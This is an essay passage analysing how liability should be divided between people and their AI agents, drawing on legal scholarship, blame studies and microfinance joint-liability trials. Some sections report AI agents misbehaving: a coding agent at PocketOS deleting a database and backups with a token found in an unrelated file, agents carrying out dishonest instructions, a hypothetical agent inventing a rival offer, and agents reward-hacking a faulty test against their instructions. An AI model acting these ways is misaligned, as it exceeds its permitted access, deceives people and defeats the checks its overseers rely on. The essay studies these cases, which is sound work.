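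Yao's comparison with contractors is imperfect because an injured party can sue a contractor when the client is not liable, but an AI agent can't pay. Yao therefore substitutes the developer, although the developer never agreed to restock Ana's shelves. Yao's comparison with a frolic also conflicts with DeMott's view that a malfunctioning program is not like an employee pursuing their own business. If courts accepted Yao's version, owners would gain a defense that agency law does not give them now.

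The four questions give reasons to raise or lower someone's share, but they do not produce percentages. Two judges could agree on every answer and still disagree on Ana's share, with one assigning her 30% and the other 60%. Yao also acknowledges that nobody has compared the framework with actual court decisions, and that users may get so used to confirmation requests that they approve them without thinking.

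### Contributions that nobody can separate

Yao's method relies on the log to show where the agent departed from its user's plan. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) argues that this is often impossible because AI agents have "fluid agency", meaning that their behavior is partly random, responds to earlier exchanges and adapts to the user's preferences. The user also adapts to the agent, and after a while nobody can tell which of them an outcome came from.

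Suppose for six months Ana approved every bulk discount her agent suggested. The agent came to favor larger orders, and her instructions became shorter, until she just told it to "get the usual deal". The $80,000 order might then reflect her habits, the agent's extrapolation from them, or both. The log would contain every message but might not show whose idea it was to buy so much.

Mukherjee and Chang would therefore stop dividing liability by origin. For high-risk uses, they suggest strict liability for developers and broader liability for the organizations that use AI, with reductions for those that test and monitor it properly. For common but smaller harms, they suggest funds that pay without proof of fault, like the American program for vaccine injuries. A cooperative could finance a small fund of this kind with a fee on every registered agent, so that suppliers would not have to wait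 for payment while members disputed the logs.

Their objection is strongest in copyright and patent law, which they also discuss, because decisions in those fields depend on who created something. To divide Ana's loss, the members need to know whether she had authorized an order of that size and who could have stopped it, which a log can often show. They don't need to know who first thought of buying in bulk. The objection is stronger against Yao's second question, about the chain that connects the goal to the harmful step. It also matters when months of routine approvals have widened an agent's authority without anyone saying so.

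Mukherjee and Chang allow that statistics might help. Researchers could estimate how much of a result came from the human's instructions and how much from the AI, and courts already accept statistical evidence in discrimination cases. In Ana's case, an expert might run the agent a thousand times with her instructions and a thousand times with more careful ones. If the agent placed a huge order in 300 of the first set and 280 of the second, her wording made little difference. The expert would need the same version of the agent, with the same memory, which the developer may no longer have.

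### What the records have to show

A cooperative that wants to divide losses needs to collect evidence before anything goes wrong. It needs records of what the agent was allowed to do, whether a person approved the particular action, and what the agent did. Mih, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Accountability*, propose a way to link such records. They use four labels:

- CAN: whether the agent had permission to act
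- WHO: which named person authorized this exact action
- WHAT: what the agent did
- AUDIT: whether the system enforced its rules correctly

A digest, a short code computed from the details of the action, links the four records. For an order, these details could include the supplier, goods and price. If Ana approved an order for $800 and the agent placed one for $80,000, the digests would differ, so her approval would not match the order. Her digital signature must cover the digest, and the system must reject backdated approvals. On the night of the $80,000 order, Ana was asleep, so there would have been no WHO record.

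The members could use these records to adjust the shares. If the CAN record had no spending limit, that would count against Ana. If she had set a limit and the agent's software ignored it, the developer's share would grow. If the cooperative's ordering system should have enforced the limit, the cooperative's share would grow instead. A valid signature would count against Ana, although it would not prove that she had read the order. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes Michael Schrage's related idea of "Reflective Escrow", in which the system holds a proposed decision and the reasons for it before acting. Ana could then review the decision and the reasons, and the members could question her about them later.

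The developer will often hold the logs, and it has an interest in what they show. Mih and colleagues would let the developer register a digest of each record with an outside service, so that others could detect later changes. A digest does not help if the developer never made a record. Yao proposes that courts hold missing or selective logs against whoever controlled the logging. This would also reduce the advantage Ana might gain from confusing records.

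The proposal is an early-stage Internet-Draft, a working document that individuals can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Its four authors submitted it on July 5, 2026, and it expires on January 6, 2027. The IETF has not endorsed it. Only the WHO part has detailed requirements, and the other three contain placeholders. A cooperative could use the four labels now, but it could not yet require software that meets the full standard.

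### The accountability horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that some human-agent groups are too autonomous for anyone to divide responsibility completely, however good the records are. They present this as a mathematical theorem. It concerns feedback loops in which people and AI agents keep reacting to one another, and it sets four conditions for a legitimate division:

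- Only those who helped cause an outcome can be responsible for it.
- Nobody's share can exceed the probability with which they could have foreseen the outcome.
- At least one participant must have a share above some minimum.
- The shares must add up to 100%.

The theorem also assumes that each AI agent's behavior is a mixture of what a human would approve and what the agent chooses independently, and that the loop settles into a single stable result. Its third assumption is that participants can foresee an outcome to some degree if and only if they have some effect on it.

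Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1: how often the agent acts outside what its human would approve, and how independent its beliefs are of the human's. An agent that scores 0.8 and 0.75 has an autonomy of 0.6. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that if Λ is the lowest autonomy among the AI agents in feedback loops with humans, nobody in the loop can foresee its result with a probability above 1 − Λ, so nobody's share of responsibility can be larger than that.

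C_min is the smallest feedback loop that contains at least one human and one AI agent, and |C_min| is the number of participants in it. Each participant can bear at most 1 − Λ of the responsibility, so together they can bear at most |C_min| × (1 − Λ). Their shares have to add up to 1, which is possible only if Λ is no higher than 1 − 1/|C_min|. This threshold is called the accountability horizon. For a loop of three participants, it is about 0.67. If Λ is 0.7, each of the three can bear at most 30%, which adds up to 90%, so 10% of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

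The size of the whole organization does not matter. A cooperative with 100 members could have a C_min of three, or no such loop at all, in which case the theorem does not apply at any level of autonomy. The theorem probably does not apply to Ana's order, because she had given her instructions earlier and was asleep when the agent acted, so the two were not reacting to each other. It is more likely to apply to the ladder safety report they wrote together over a month.

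The formula gives a threshold of 0.5 for a pair of one person and one AI agent, and Tibebu and Shemtaga list that figure. But their proof does not seem to cover a group of two. It assumes that each participant's foresight is limited because they have to predict at least one other autonomous agent. Ana has to predict her AI agent, but the agent has to predict only Ana, and the theorem does not give humans an autonomy score. If Λ is 0.8, Ana can bear at most 20% of the responsibility, while nothing in the proof prevents the AI agent from bearing the other 80%. The shares then add up to 100%, but the 80% belongs to software that can't pay.

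More generally, the proof's conclusion that participants can't foresee the result with high probability does not follow from its finding that they have limited information about what the others will do. If nine out of ten orders of a certain kind go unsold, Ana can foresee that result with 90% confidence without knowing anything about her agent's reasoning. Tibebu and Shemtaga include this kind of baseline probability in an inequality in their appendix but leave it out of the final limit. Their tests on 3,000 computer-generated groups do not resolve this, because the tests apply the same formula. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that the tests check only whether the model is consistent with itself.

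Even with a sound proof, the second condition would not match what courts mean by foreseeability. A driver who runs a red light might have a 2% chance of hitting someone, but a court can hold the driver fully liable for the collision. Courts consider whether a reasonable person would have guarded against the risk, and a reasonable person may guard against an unlikely accident. Strict liability does not depend on this kind of prediction either. Under joint and several liability, each of three wrongdoers may owe the injured party 100% of the damages, so their liabilities do not have to add up to 100%.

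Organizations also mean something different by accountability. Under Bovens's definition, the members can hold Ana accountable at their meeting without dividing responsibility into percentages. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that an organization can give up one of their conditions, and mention joint and several liability as a precedent for holding several parties responsible together. A bylaw that made Ana pay the full $80,000 would break their rule about foresight, but so does the ordinary rule that an employer pays for an employee's careless driving.

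## Does the person have enough control to be blamed for what the agent does?

The main fairness objection to treating each person and their AI agent as one unit is that a cooperative will always find a human to hold accountable, even if that human could not have prevented the harm. Ana was asleep when her agent ordered $80,000 of goods. She did not train the model and could not have read its reasoning in advance. If the members blame her anyway, it may only be because she was the easiest person to find.

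According to *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), philosophers usually set two conditions for moral responsibility: the person must have helped cause the outcome and understood the situation well enough. Ana meets the first condition, at least loosely, because she gave the agent access to the ordering system. Whether she meets the second depends on what someone in her position could have known about the agent.

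### The moral crumple zone

In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gave the name "moral crumple zone" to cases where the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system they only partly controlled. Blaming the operator protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, and they stalled the plane. In a passage quoted in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), Elish attributes the crash mainly to interactions between the pilots and the automation, which no certification covers. Because the autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way its certification recognized, only the pilots were left to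 blame.

The pilots did make mistakes, so an operator in a moral crumple zone may be at fault. But an inquiry that examines only the operator leaves the design unchanged. Ana could be blamed in the same way. If her AI agent did roughly what its vendor advertised, nobody can point to a defect, and she is the only part of the system left to criticize.

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) distinguishes the moral crumple zone from a "liability sink", a person who bears the legal costs, often because they are the easiest to sue. A cooperative can prevent one without the other. If an insurer pays the $80,000, Ana is no longer a liability sink, but she is still in a moral crumple zone if the members go on treating her as careless without examining what she did.

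### Workers who explain decisions they did not make

For *From Tool to Agent* (2026), Lee, Lee and Mutlu interviewed 16 American workers about the AI systems they used. Six of the workers were in healthcare, five in finance and five in management. The interviews took place at their workplaces and lasted about 90 minutes.

The doctors kept both the final decision and the responsibility for it, but the bank employees had to explain to customers loan decisions that automated systems had made. One said of the customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." Another had no explanation when two friends in very similar situations got opposite answers. Some knew of customers whose bankruptcies had followed a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance, but they had few ways to record such exceptions in the system.

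In management, the systems scheduled shifts or recommended decisions. A recruiting director could accept a recommendation without explanation, but would have to justify rejecting it to colleagues. The power to overrule an AI system gives a person less control if using it is harder than accepting the recommendation. Lee and colleagues call the general problem "accountability-authority asymmetry": workers still answer for outcomes after the authority to decide has moved to the AI.

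The sample is small, and each kind of AI role appeared in only one field, so the effect of the role is hard to separate from that of the industry. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes a longer field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology that found a similar pattern. Employers expected workers to defend decisions the AI had made. When discussing these decisions no longer taught workers anything, having to explain them often turned into pressure to agree with them.

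Ana has more control than the bank employees because she chose her AI agent and could have limited its spending. An employee whose company requires them to sponsor an agent is much closer to the bank employees' position. The fairness objection is therefore stronger when an employer creates the pair than when a member chooses to. It would also be stronger in a community like Yang's, where nobody can take part without an AI agent.

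### An expert panel on autonomous agents

In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of AI experts whether they agreed with the statement "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." Of the 29 who answered, 72% agreed or strongly agreed, 17% disagreed or strongly disagreed, and 10% were neutral.

Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore, who was in the majority, argued that talking as if agents "decide" makes it easier for companies and governments to escape responsibility. Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed with the statement, arguing that such governance does not necessarily fail. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management would not treat agents as autonomous in high-stakes decisions but thought doing so might be fine elsewhere.

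The panel's answer supports holding humans accountable but does not settle which ones. The article on the results recommends naming an accountable person for every decision and also governing the whole system, including the developers and the business that deploys the agent. SmarterArticles objects that these recommendations are in tension, because naming someone is much easier than building a working system of shared responsibility. In the cooperative, Ana's name would be on the registration form from the first day, but getting a contribution from the developer could take a lawsuit.

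### How people divide blame between a human and an AI

If the members meet about Ana, their intuitions about blame will affect the result. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 people in total. Participants read about a bank's two-member lending team, which consisted of either two humans or a human and an AI system. The team had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, and nothing in the story indicated which member had caused it.

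Participants rated the human 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the partner was an AI than when it was another human. These differences were small to fairly large (0.24 to 0.71 standard deviations). They appeared even when participants imagined being the human themselves. In the first study, participants rated their own responsibility at 48 with an AI partner and 41 with a human one. The best-fitting explanation was that people saw the AI as less autonomous, and therefore less able to have acted differently.

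The results in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) seem to point the other way. In the basic story, a user asks an AI system to make money, and it chooses to do so by hacking bank accounts. Fifty participants gave the AI an average of 78 points of blame out of 100 and the user 45, an effect size of 0.66. A second experiment, with about 160 people, added a version in which the user told the AI to hack the accounts. In that version, participants blamed the user more, by 87 points to 47.

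The two sets of results are compatible if people blame whoever chose the harmful act when they know who that was, and tend to blame the human when they don't. In that case, Ana would want good records for the meeting, because a log showing that the agent chose the quantity might reduce the blame on her. Without a log, the members might assume that the mistake was hers. In court she could have the opposite incentive, since confusing records would help her under Beckers and Teubner's hybrid rule.

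Carro and Lagnado also found that blame depends on how many other parties the story mentions. When they added a developer that had skipped its security tests, participants rated the user less harshly but hardly changed their view of the AI. When they described the AI as two components, a language model and a tool that carried out its plan, average blame for the user fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing. A member could therefore attract less blame by describing one AI agent as a chain of five. Grouping all of a member's agents into one pair removes this advantage when the cooperative decides who pays.

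Both teams used short fictional stories and measured what people feel rather than what is fair. These feelings would also be a poor way to divide the payment. If the members split the $80,000 in proportion to 78 points of blame for the AI and 45 for the user, the AI agent would owe about $50,700, which it can't pay.

### Approvals that give no real control

A cooperative that asks Ana to approve each large order may not resolve the fairness objection, because approval does not always give a person control. Faas and colleagues had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI system let each person choose from six, four, two or one of the possible actions. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.

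Participants who had only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, but they did not hold the developer more responsible. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six, so even a little choice was enough to make people feel responsible.

This may tempt designers to add a "pseudo-choice", which Faas and colleagues warn about. A pseudo-choice is an option that makes the overseer feel responsible without letting them prevent harm. For example, the ordering system might show Ana a product code and the buttons "approve" and "cancel", but not the quantity or the total price. Her approval should count against her only if she had the information and time to judge the order.

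Users seem to want a real final check. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of 20 students using a general-purpose AI agent, all 20 named the lack of a confirmation step as the riskiest part of an email task. They had asked for the email and generally liked the agent's work, but still wanted to approve the sending separately. The developer mainly decides whether a product offers this step, although the owner can choose a different product.

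People may also fail to notice the problems that matter most. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about ways agents depart from what their users expect. The failures they rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. Participants who had already experienced a failure rated it easier to notice than those who had not. Ana's first unwanted order is therefore weaker evidence of carelessness than a second one of the same kind would be.

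She could watch every step. But Mittal and colleagues paraphrase a post by a Reddit user who did this and found that the work took several times longer than doing it alone.

### What could the owner of PocketOS have known?

On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent working on a routine task deleted the main database and backups of PocketOS, which provides software to car-rental companies. Aquino (2026) reports in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* that the agent had run into a problem with its credentials and made the deletion using an access token it found in an unrelated file.

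PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, could hardly have predicted that the agent would try to fix a credentials problem by deleting a storage volume. He may not have remembered that the token was in that file, or known how much access it gave. But he could have asked which files the agent could read, and whether one command could destroy both the database and its backups. Neither question requires insight into the model's reasoning, and the answers would have helped guard against many other accidents.

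Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that a deletion like this always results from human decisions, because someone set the permissions, someone designed the training, and someone authorized the deployment. They are right that the failure cannot be put down to the agent's autonomy alone. But these may be three different people, and Crane did not train the model. Medsker and Virmani also accept that no one controls every step and that agents can act faster than people can intervene. An owner deserves blame at most for the precautions they neglected, which may be much less than the blame for everything that followed.

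### How delegation weakens a person's own restraint

An owner may also have more influence over an agent's conduct than they admit. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a task that rewarded cheating. Participants watched ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for each point they reported. Honest reports would earn 35 cents on average, while reporting ten sixes would earn 60.

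In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or gave instructions to a machine that reported for them. The instructions took three forms:

| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| They told the machine what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| They chose one of three sets of examples to train the machine | About 50% |
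| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

To cheat by writing rules, a participant had to write an instruction such as "if the roll is 2, report 6". With the dial, they could ask for profit without explicitly telling the machine to misreport. Köbis and colleagues attribute the difference to the moral discomfort of asking for dishonesty explicitly. They found almost the same rates in a second experiment, in which 801 participants could choose whether to delegate. The 15% figure needs some care because any setting short of full accuracy counted as at least partial cheating, and some people who chose a middle setting may not have thought of it that way.

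Ana would give her AI agent written instructions, and people behaved better when they gave instructions that way. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for both human and machine agents. They described about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to.

About half of the human agents, however, refused to cheat fully, even though they earned more by following instructions, while the AI agents overwhelmingly complied. The experimenters used GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer models may refuse more often. The most effective safeguard was adding a strongly worded ban on the specific form of cheating to the user's instructions, but an owner who hopes to profit from cheating is unlikely to add one.

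Suppose Ana tells her AI agent to get the lowest price from a supplier "whatever it takes", and it invents a rival offer. She never asked for a lie, but her instruction made one more likely, and she would have kept the savings. A human buyer might have refused to mislead the supplier, so an owner who replaces that buyer with software may lose a check on their own conduct.

If the cooperative excused members for everything they had not explicitly requested, members would have a reason to give vague instructions. Yao's proposal has this weakness because it reduces the responsibility of users who set only the goal and leave the method to the agent. Some users do this because they trust the agent, but others would rather not know how it reaches the goal.

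### Paying without being blamed

The usual reply to the fairness objection is that strict liability does not depend on blame. Ana chose to use an AI agent and benefits from it, so she pays when it harms others, even if she did nothing wrong. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) recommends strict liability for the people who configure AI agents, so that companies cannot avoid liability by pointing to an agent's apparent reasoning.

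Strict liability also requires less foresight from Ana than blame does. Suppose her agent saves her $3,000 of work a year and has a 2% annual chance of causing an $80,000 loss. The expected loss is $1,600 a year, so the agent is still worth using, and she can insure against the risk. If the chance is 5%, the expected loss is $4,000, and she would do better to lower the spending limit, choose another product or order by hand. To decide, she needs only a rough idea of how often such agents fail, which she can get from an insurer's premium, and doesn't have to predict any particular order.

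This reply works only for people who can choose, limit and insure their agents. Someone who is required to sponsor an agent and cannot change its settings may be unable to do any of these, so their employer should pay instead. Even for Ana, an $80,000 bill could be worse than most punishments. A cooperative that makes members pay even when they are not at fault should therefore require insurance or cap what an agent can spend.

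Strict liability justifies making Ana pay the supplier. The cooperative can also withdraw her agent's access to the ordering system without blaming her, because the purpose is to prevent another bad order. It could restore access once she has set a spending limit or switched to a different agent. But this reasoning doesn't justify stopping her from ordering by hand, so suspending both Ana and her agent would go too far unless she was also at fault.

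Strict liability also doesn't justify expelling her for misconduct, fining her on top of the supplier's loss, or reprimanding her publicly. These penalties imply that she did something wrong, so the members would need evidence of her own misconduct, such as ignoring earlier warnings, removing a spending limit, hiding the order, or setting a goal she knew the agent could reach only by cheating. The agent's own account of why it placed the order would be poor evidence. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* dismisses such explanations as after-the-fact inventions and recommends relying on records the surrounding system captured at the time.

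The members could settle the supplier's claim first and hold any disciplinary hearing separately. Otherwise they might treat the size of the loss as proof that Ana was careless, although the same missing spending limit could just as easily have led to an unwanted $80 order.

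## What happened when people were made liable for one another?

A cooperative that suspends Ana and her AI agent together makes each formally answerable for what the other does. Lenders to poor households have applied a similar rule to people since the 1970s. In joint-liability lending, which the Grameen Bank of Bangladesh pioneered, members of a small group borrow without collateral and must cover one another's missed payments. Economists have compared these loans with ordinary ones in several countries, and the results give some idea of whether people become more careful when they must answer for each other.

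### Why joint liability should work

Suppose five shopkeepers on the same street each borrow $90. The bank can't tell which of them are reliable or what they do with the money, and it has little to seize if they don't repay. The shopkeepers know much more about one another. If the five must cover one another's missed payments, they have a reason to turn away a reckless partner, to notice when a partner's shop stays shut, and to press anyone who has the money but won't pay.

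Stiglitz (1990), in *Peer Monitoring and Credit Markets*, attributes much of the Grameen Bank's financial success to neighbors watching each other. But joint liability also moves risk from the bank to people who are less able to bear it. If one shopkeeper falls ill and can't pay, the other four each owe another $22.50.

The extra debt can also make reliable borrowers default. Giné and Karlan (2009), in *Group versus Individual Liability*, describe a model by the economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate in which people who would have repaid their own loans default because the group as a whole can't repay. Suppose two of the five shopkeepers have no money, so the other three owe $150 each. If each of the three values access to future loans at $120, they would have paid $90 to keep it, but they won't pay $150. The bank then loses $450, instead of the $180 it would have lost if each shopkeeper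 were liable only for their own loan.

Borrowers who are liable for one another's loans might repay if they fear losing their neighbors' respect. According to *Group lending under dynamic incentives as a borrower discipline device* (2000), Besley and Coate's case for joint liability depends on a credible threat of heavy social penalties. Breza, who studies how borrowers influence each other, cites evidence that joint liability had perverse effects during a default episode in Karnataka, India.

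Sharing can weaken incentives even when everyone has money. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, analyzed teams whose members divide what they produce. Suppose two partners split their earnings equally. An extra day's work costs a partner $60 in effort and earns the team $100, but that partner receives only $50, so neither works the extra day. An outsider can solve this by paying out the earnings only if they reach $200, which takes an extra day from both. Each partner then gets $100 for $60 of effort, and nothing if either skips the extra day. The outsider has to keep any forfeited money, because the threat wouldn't work if the partners expected to share it later.

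A bank acts as this outsider when it refuses new loans to a whole group after one member defaults. For Ana and her AI agent, the outsider would be the cooperative.

### Two trials in the Philippines

Giné and Karlan tested joint liability with the Green Bank of Caraga, which lent to women who ran small businesses. First loans were between $18 and $90, and the women repaid them at weekly meetings of their lending center. A center typically started with 15 to 30 members, who were divided into groups of five. The members of each group guaranteed one another's loans, and if they couldn't cover a missed payment, the rest of the center had to.

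Starting in August 2004, the bank converted about half of its 169 centers on the island of Leyte, chosen at random, to individual liability. The women still met every week and paid in front of each other, but nobody owed anything for a neighbor's missed payment. Those who already had loans had chosen their partners under the old rule, so any change in their repayment would show the effect of watching and pressuring each other, separately from that of choosing good partners.

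Repayment did not change measurably over three years. In the converted centers, existing borrowers' loans were about 1 percentage point less likely to be in default 30 days after they were due. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.3 points lower to 2.2 points higher, so the trial rules out a large increase in defaults but not a small one.

About a year after the first conversions, women in converted centers were worse at saying who had missed payments and at predicting who would. Joint liability therefore seems to have encouraged members to monitor each other, as Stiglitz's theory predicts, but the extra monitoring made no measurable difference to repayment.

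J-PAL's *Group Versus Individual Liability in the Philippines* reports that centers converted to individual liability attracted more new clients and were 13.7 percentage points (37%) less likely to dissolve. Groups often clapped when the bank announced the change. Existing members also tended to know newcomers better than members of other centers did, perhaps because they could now invite close friends without having to punish them for a missed payment. However, the average loan was smaller, and the bank's overall profitability stayed the same.

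The effect also varied among borrowers. Women with weaker social ties were more likely to default after the conversion than similar women who remained under joint liability. Giné and Karlan suggest that women with weaker ties had less to lose from the shame of defaulting in public.

For the second trial, the bank randomly assigned 124 new communities to joint liability, individual liability, or joint liability for the first loan only. It opened centers in 68 of them. Repayment was again similar under all three rules, this time over two years. But loan officers spent about 90 minutes more per week on repayment at each individual-liability center than at a joint-liability one. This extra work may have replaced pressure from neighbors. Some officers were reluctant to lend without guarantors, so the 68 communities are not a random selection from the 124.

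Both trials compare individual liability with a fairly mild form of joint liability. Even before the change, Green Bank gave new loans to women in good standing while others in their group were in default. Every center also kept its weekly meetings, so a woman who missed a payment still had to face her neighbors. The trials show that a lender can drop the formal guarantee under these conditions, but they don't show that peer pressure has no effect.

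### Evidence from Mongolia, India and Pakistan

A Mongolian trial without the public meetings still found no difference in repayment between group and individual loans. In *Group lending or individual lending?*, Attanasio, Augsburg and colleagues (2011) studied 1,148 women in 40 villages. The lender offered group loans in 15 villages, individual loans in another 15 and neither in the remaining ten. However, 91% of the individual loans had collateral, worth close to 90% of the loan on average, while groups mainly put up joint savings worth 20% of the loan. The result suggests that joint liability can secure repayment as well as collateral does, but it gives little evidence of how borrowers would behave with neither.

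Women in villages offered group loans also became more likely to own a business, and their households consumed more food, whereas individual loans had no significant effect on either overall. Women offered group loans gave less money to friends and relatives. Attanasio and colleagues think joint liability may have discouraged borrowers from using loans for purposes other than investment.

Joint liability looks much better in a study of Saath, a small lender in the Indian city of Ahmedabad. In November 2007, Saath switched from individual loans to loans for groups of three to six people. Existing borrowers moved to group loans when their old loans ended, so both kinds of loan coexisted for some months. In *Liability Structure in Small-Scale Finance* (2012), Carpena, Cole and colleagues followed 276 people who borrowed under both rules. These borrowers had missed almost 20% of their monthly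 payments on individual loans. Carpena and colleagues estimate that group lending reduced the chance of a missed payment by 11.2 percentage points.

Saath changed several other things at the same time. The interest rate rose from 18% to 24%, the average loan grew from about 10,000 to 18,000 rupees, and loan officers began to collect from a group leader instead of visiting each borrower. The higher interest rate should have made repayment harder, so it doesn't explain the improvement. The larger loans might explain it, since borrowers had more to lose if Saath refused to lend to them again. But Carpena and colleagues found no sign that borrowers whose limits rose most improved most.

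*Repaying Microcredit Loans* (Mahmud, 2015) avoids most of these complications. Akhuwat, a lender in Pakistan, switched to joint liability in February 2011 without changing its other terms or introducing group meetings. The 2,029 people who borrowed under both rules were about 40% less likely to miss a monthly payment under joint liability. The old loans weren't purely individual, since each required one guarantor, who could not borrow until the loan ended.

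The studies measured different things, which makes their results easier to reconcile. Giné and Karlan measured money still owed when a loan was due or some time later, while the Indian and Pakistani studies counted missed monthly payments. Akhuwat's borrowers almost always eventually repaid, with a default rate below 0.2%. Joint liability may therefore make people pay on time more often without changing how many eventually repay.

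Some of the improvement may also come from partners covering for each other. Akhuwat accepted a group's monthly payment from any member as long as it was complete. If one borrower was short of cash and another made up the difference, the lender would have recorded no missed payment, even if the first borrower was no more careful than before.

Finally, the Indian and Pakistani results come from people who were willing to join a group. Almost 80% of Saath's borrowers who could have moved to a group loan didn't take one, nor did about 70% of Akhuwat's. Some probably had no further need to borrow, but others may have disliked the new rule. The randomized trials are better evidence of what happens when an organization imposes joint liability on everyone, and they show no gain in repayment.

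### A laboratory test with teams of two

Wu and Bayer (2025), in *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?*, studied pairs in which one partner does the work and the other shares the reward, unlike lending groups, whose members all do the same thing. They put 248 people into teams of two, each with a contestant and a manager. Teams competed two at a time for a prize over 20 rounds. The contestant chose how much effort to make and received two-thirds of the team's winnings, and the manager received the rest.

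In each round, both partners said whether they wanted the team to cheat, and the computer followed one partner's choice at random. Cheating made the contestant's effort more effective, but there was a 25% chance that an audit would catch it. In some sessions the contestant paid the whole fine, and in others the manager paid a third of it.

| Fine | Who paid | Contestants choosing to cheat | Managers choosing to cheat | All choices to cheat |
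|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Contestant only | 42% | 80% | 61% |
| High | Both | 50% | 56% | 53% |
| Low | Contestant only | 45% | 80% | 62% |
| Low | Both | 62% | 62% | 62% |

When Wu and Bayer split the fine between managers and contestants, managers cheated less and contestants cheated more, because each dollar shifted to the manager left the contestant with a dollar less to pay. Total cheating fell only when the fine was high, and then only in the last ten rounds.

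Like the contestants, Ana would have less reason to be careful if her cooperative halved her fine because her AI agent deserved half the blame. The agent can't pay, so it would not become more careful to make up for this. If the fine is meant to deter carelessness, the cooperative should charge Ana all of it.

### Which mechanisms work with an AI agent?

Ana can probably choose her AI agent more carefully than a shopkeeper can choose a neighbor, since she could try it on small orders first. Mahmud found that borrowers who had more time before their old loan ended were more likely to form groups with people they already knew, and paid more reliably. A cooperative might get a similar benefit by requiring a month's trial before an AI agent can place large orders.

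In a lending model by Maitreesh Ghatak, which Carpena and colleagues summarize, safe borrowers pair up with each other, leaving risky borrowers to do the same. Joint liability therefore helps the lender tell them apart. But the AI agent doesn't choose Ana, and a software company sells the same agent to careful and careless owners, so registering her with a popular product reveals little about how she will supervise it.

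Ana can also watch her AI agent, and liability would give her a reason to. But shopkeepers see each other's shops in the course of an ordinary day, while watching the agent would take up time that Ana bought it to save. In the Philippine research, joint liability made women better informed about their partners without improving repayment, so a cooperative shouldn't assume that members who read more logs will have fewer bad orders.

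Of these mechanisms, social pressure carries over least. A shopkeeper who defaults may lose friends and the chance of an informal loan from a neighbor. An AI agent has no standing among neighbors, so Ana can't shame it into behaving better. She can change its settings or replace it, which is more control than shopkeepers have over one another. This can correct a problem, but the threat of it doesn't deter the agent. The agent also has no savings, so it can't cover her missed payments as another borrower might.

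The pressure on Ana would have to come from the other 99 members. Giné and Karlan think some women repaid their loans to protect their reputations, even after their neighbors stopped being liable for them. The cooperative could use the same motive by having members report their own agents' mistakes at regular meetings, without making anyone pay for another member's agent.

The cooperative could also copy the lenders more closely and have groups of five members guarantee one another's agents. If Ana couldn't pay any of the $80,000, her four partners would owe $20,000 each. Many members would refuse to join such a group or would leave after the first large claim, and the higher survival rate of the converted Philippine centers suggests that this is a real problem. The cooperative would probably do better to keep each member responsible for their own agents and pay someone to check large orders,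 as Green Bank's loan officers did with their extra 90 minutes.

Besley and Coate's warning applies to a single member too. If belonging to the cooperative is worth $10,000 to Ana, the threat of expulsion may persuade her to pay a $5,000 bill, but not one for $80,000. She might leave instead, and the supplier would have to sue her. A spending limit keeps the bill small enough for the threat to work.

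Holmstrom's problem arises between Ana and the developer of her AI agent, but not between Ana and the agent, because the agent has no money at stake. Suppose either Ana or the developer could spend $3,000 on a precaution that prevents an expected loss of $4,000. If they divide losses equally, each would save only $2,000, so neither will pay for the precaution alone. They could agree to split the cost, but Ana probably can't negotiate with a large software company.

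An outsider could restore the incentive by charging Ana and the developer the full $80,000 each when an order goes wrong. The supplier would get $80,000, and the other $80,000 would have to go somewhere that benefits neither of them, such as a fund for other unpaid suppliers. But few developers would accept these terms, and Ana couldn't afford them without insurance.

### AI agents as monitors

In a lending group, every member watches the others. A human-agent pair could work the same way if the AI agent reported Ana when she told it to deceive a supplier. It would have a record of all her instructions. But she has no reason to choose an agent that reports her, and the AI agents in Köbis and colleagues' experiments mostly carried out dishonest instructions. The cooperative would probably have to choose and run any software that monitored Ana.

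There is better evidence on how AI agents respond to misconduct by other AI agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents from six leading models. Each agent had to write a program and run it against a set of tests, one of which was faulty and failed every correct program. The instructions banned code written just to pass a particular test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task properly. An agent that got past the faulty test anyway counted as cheating.

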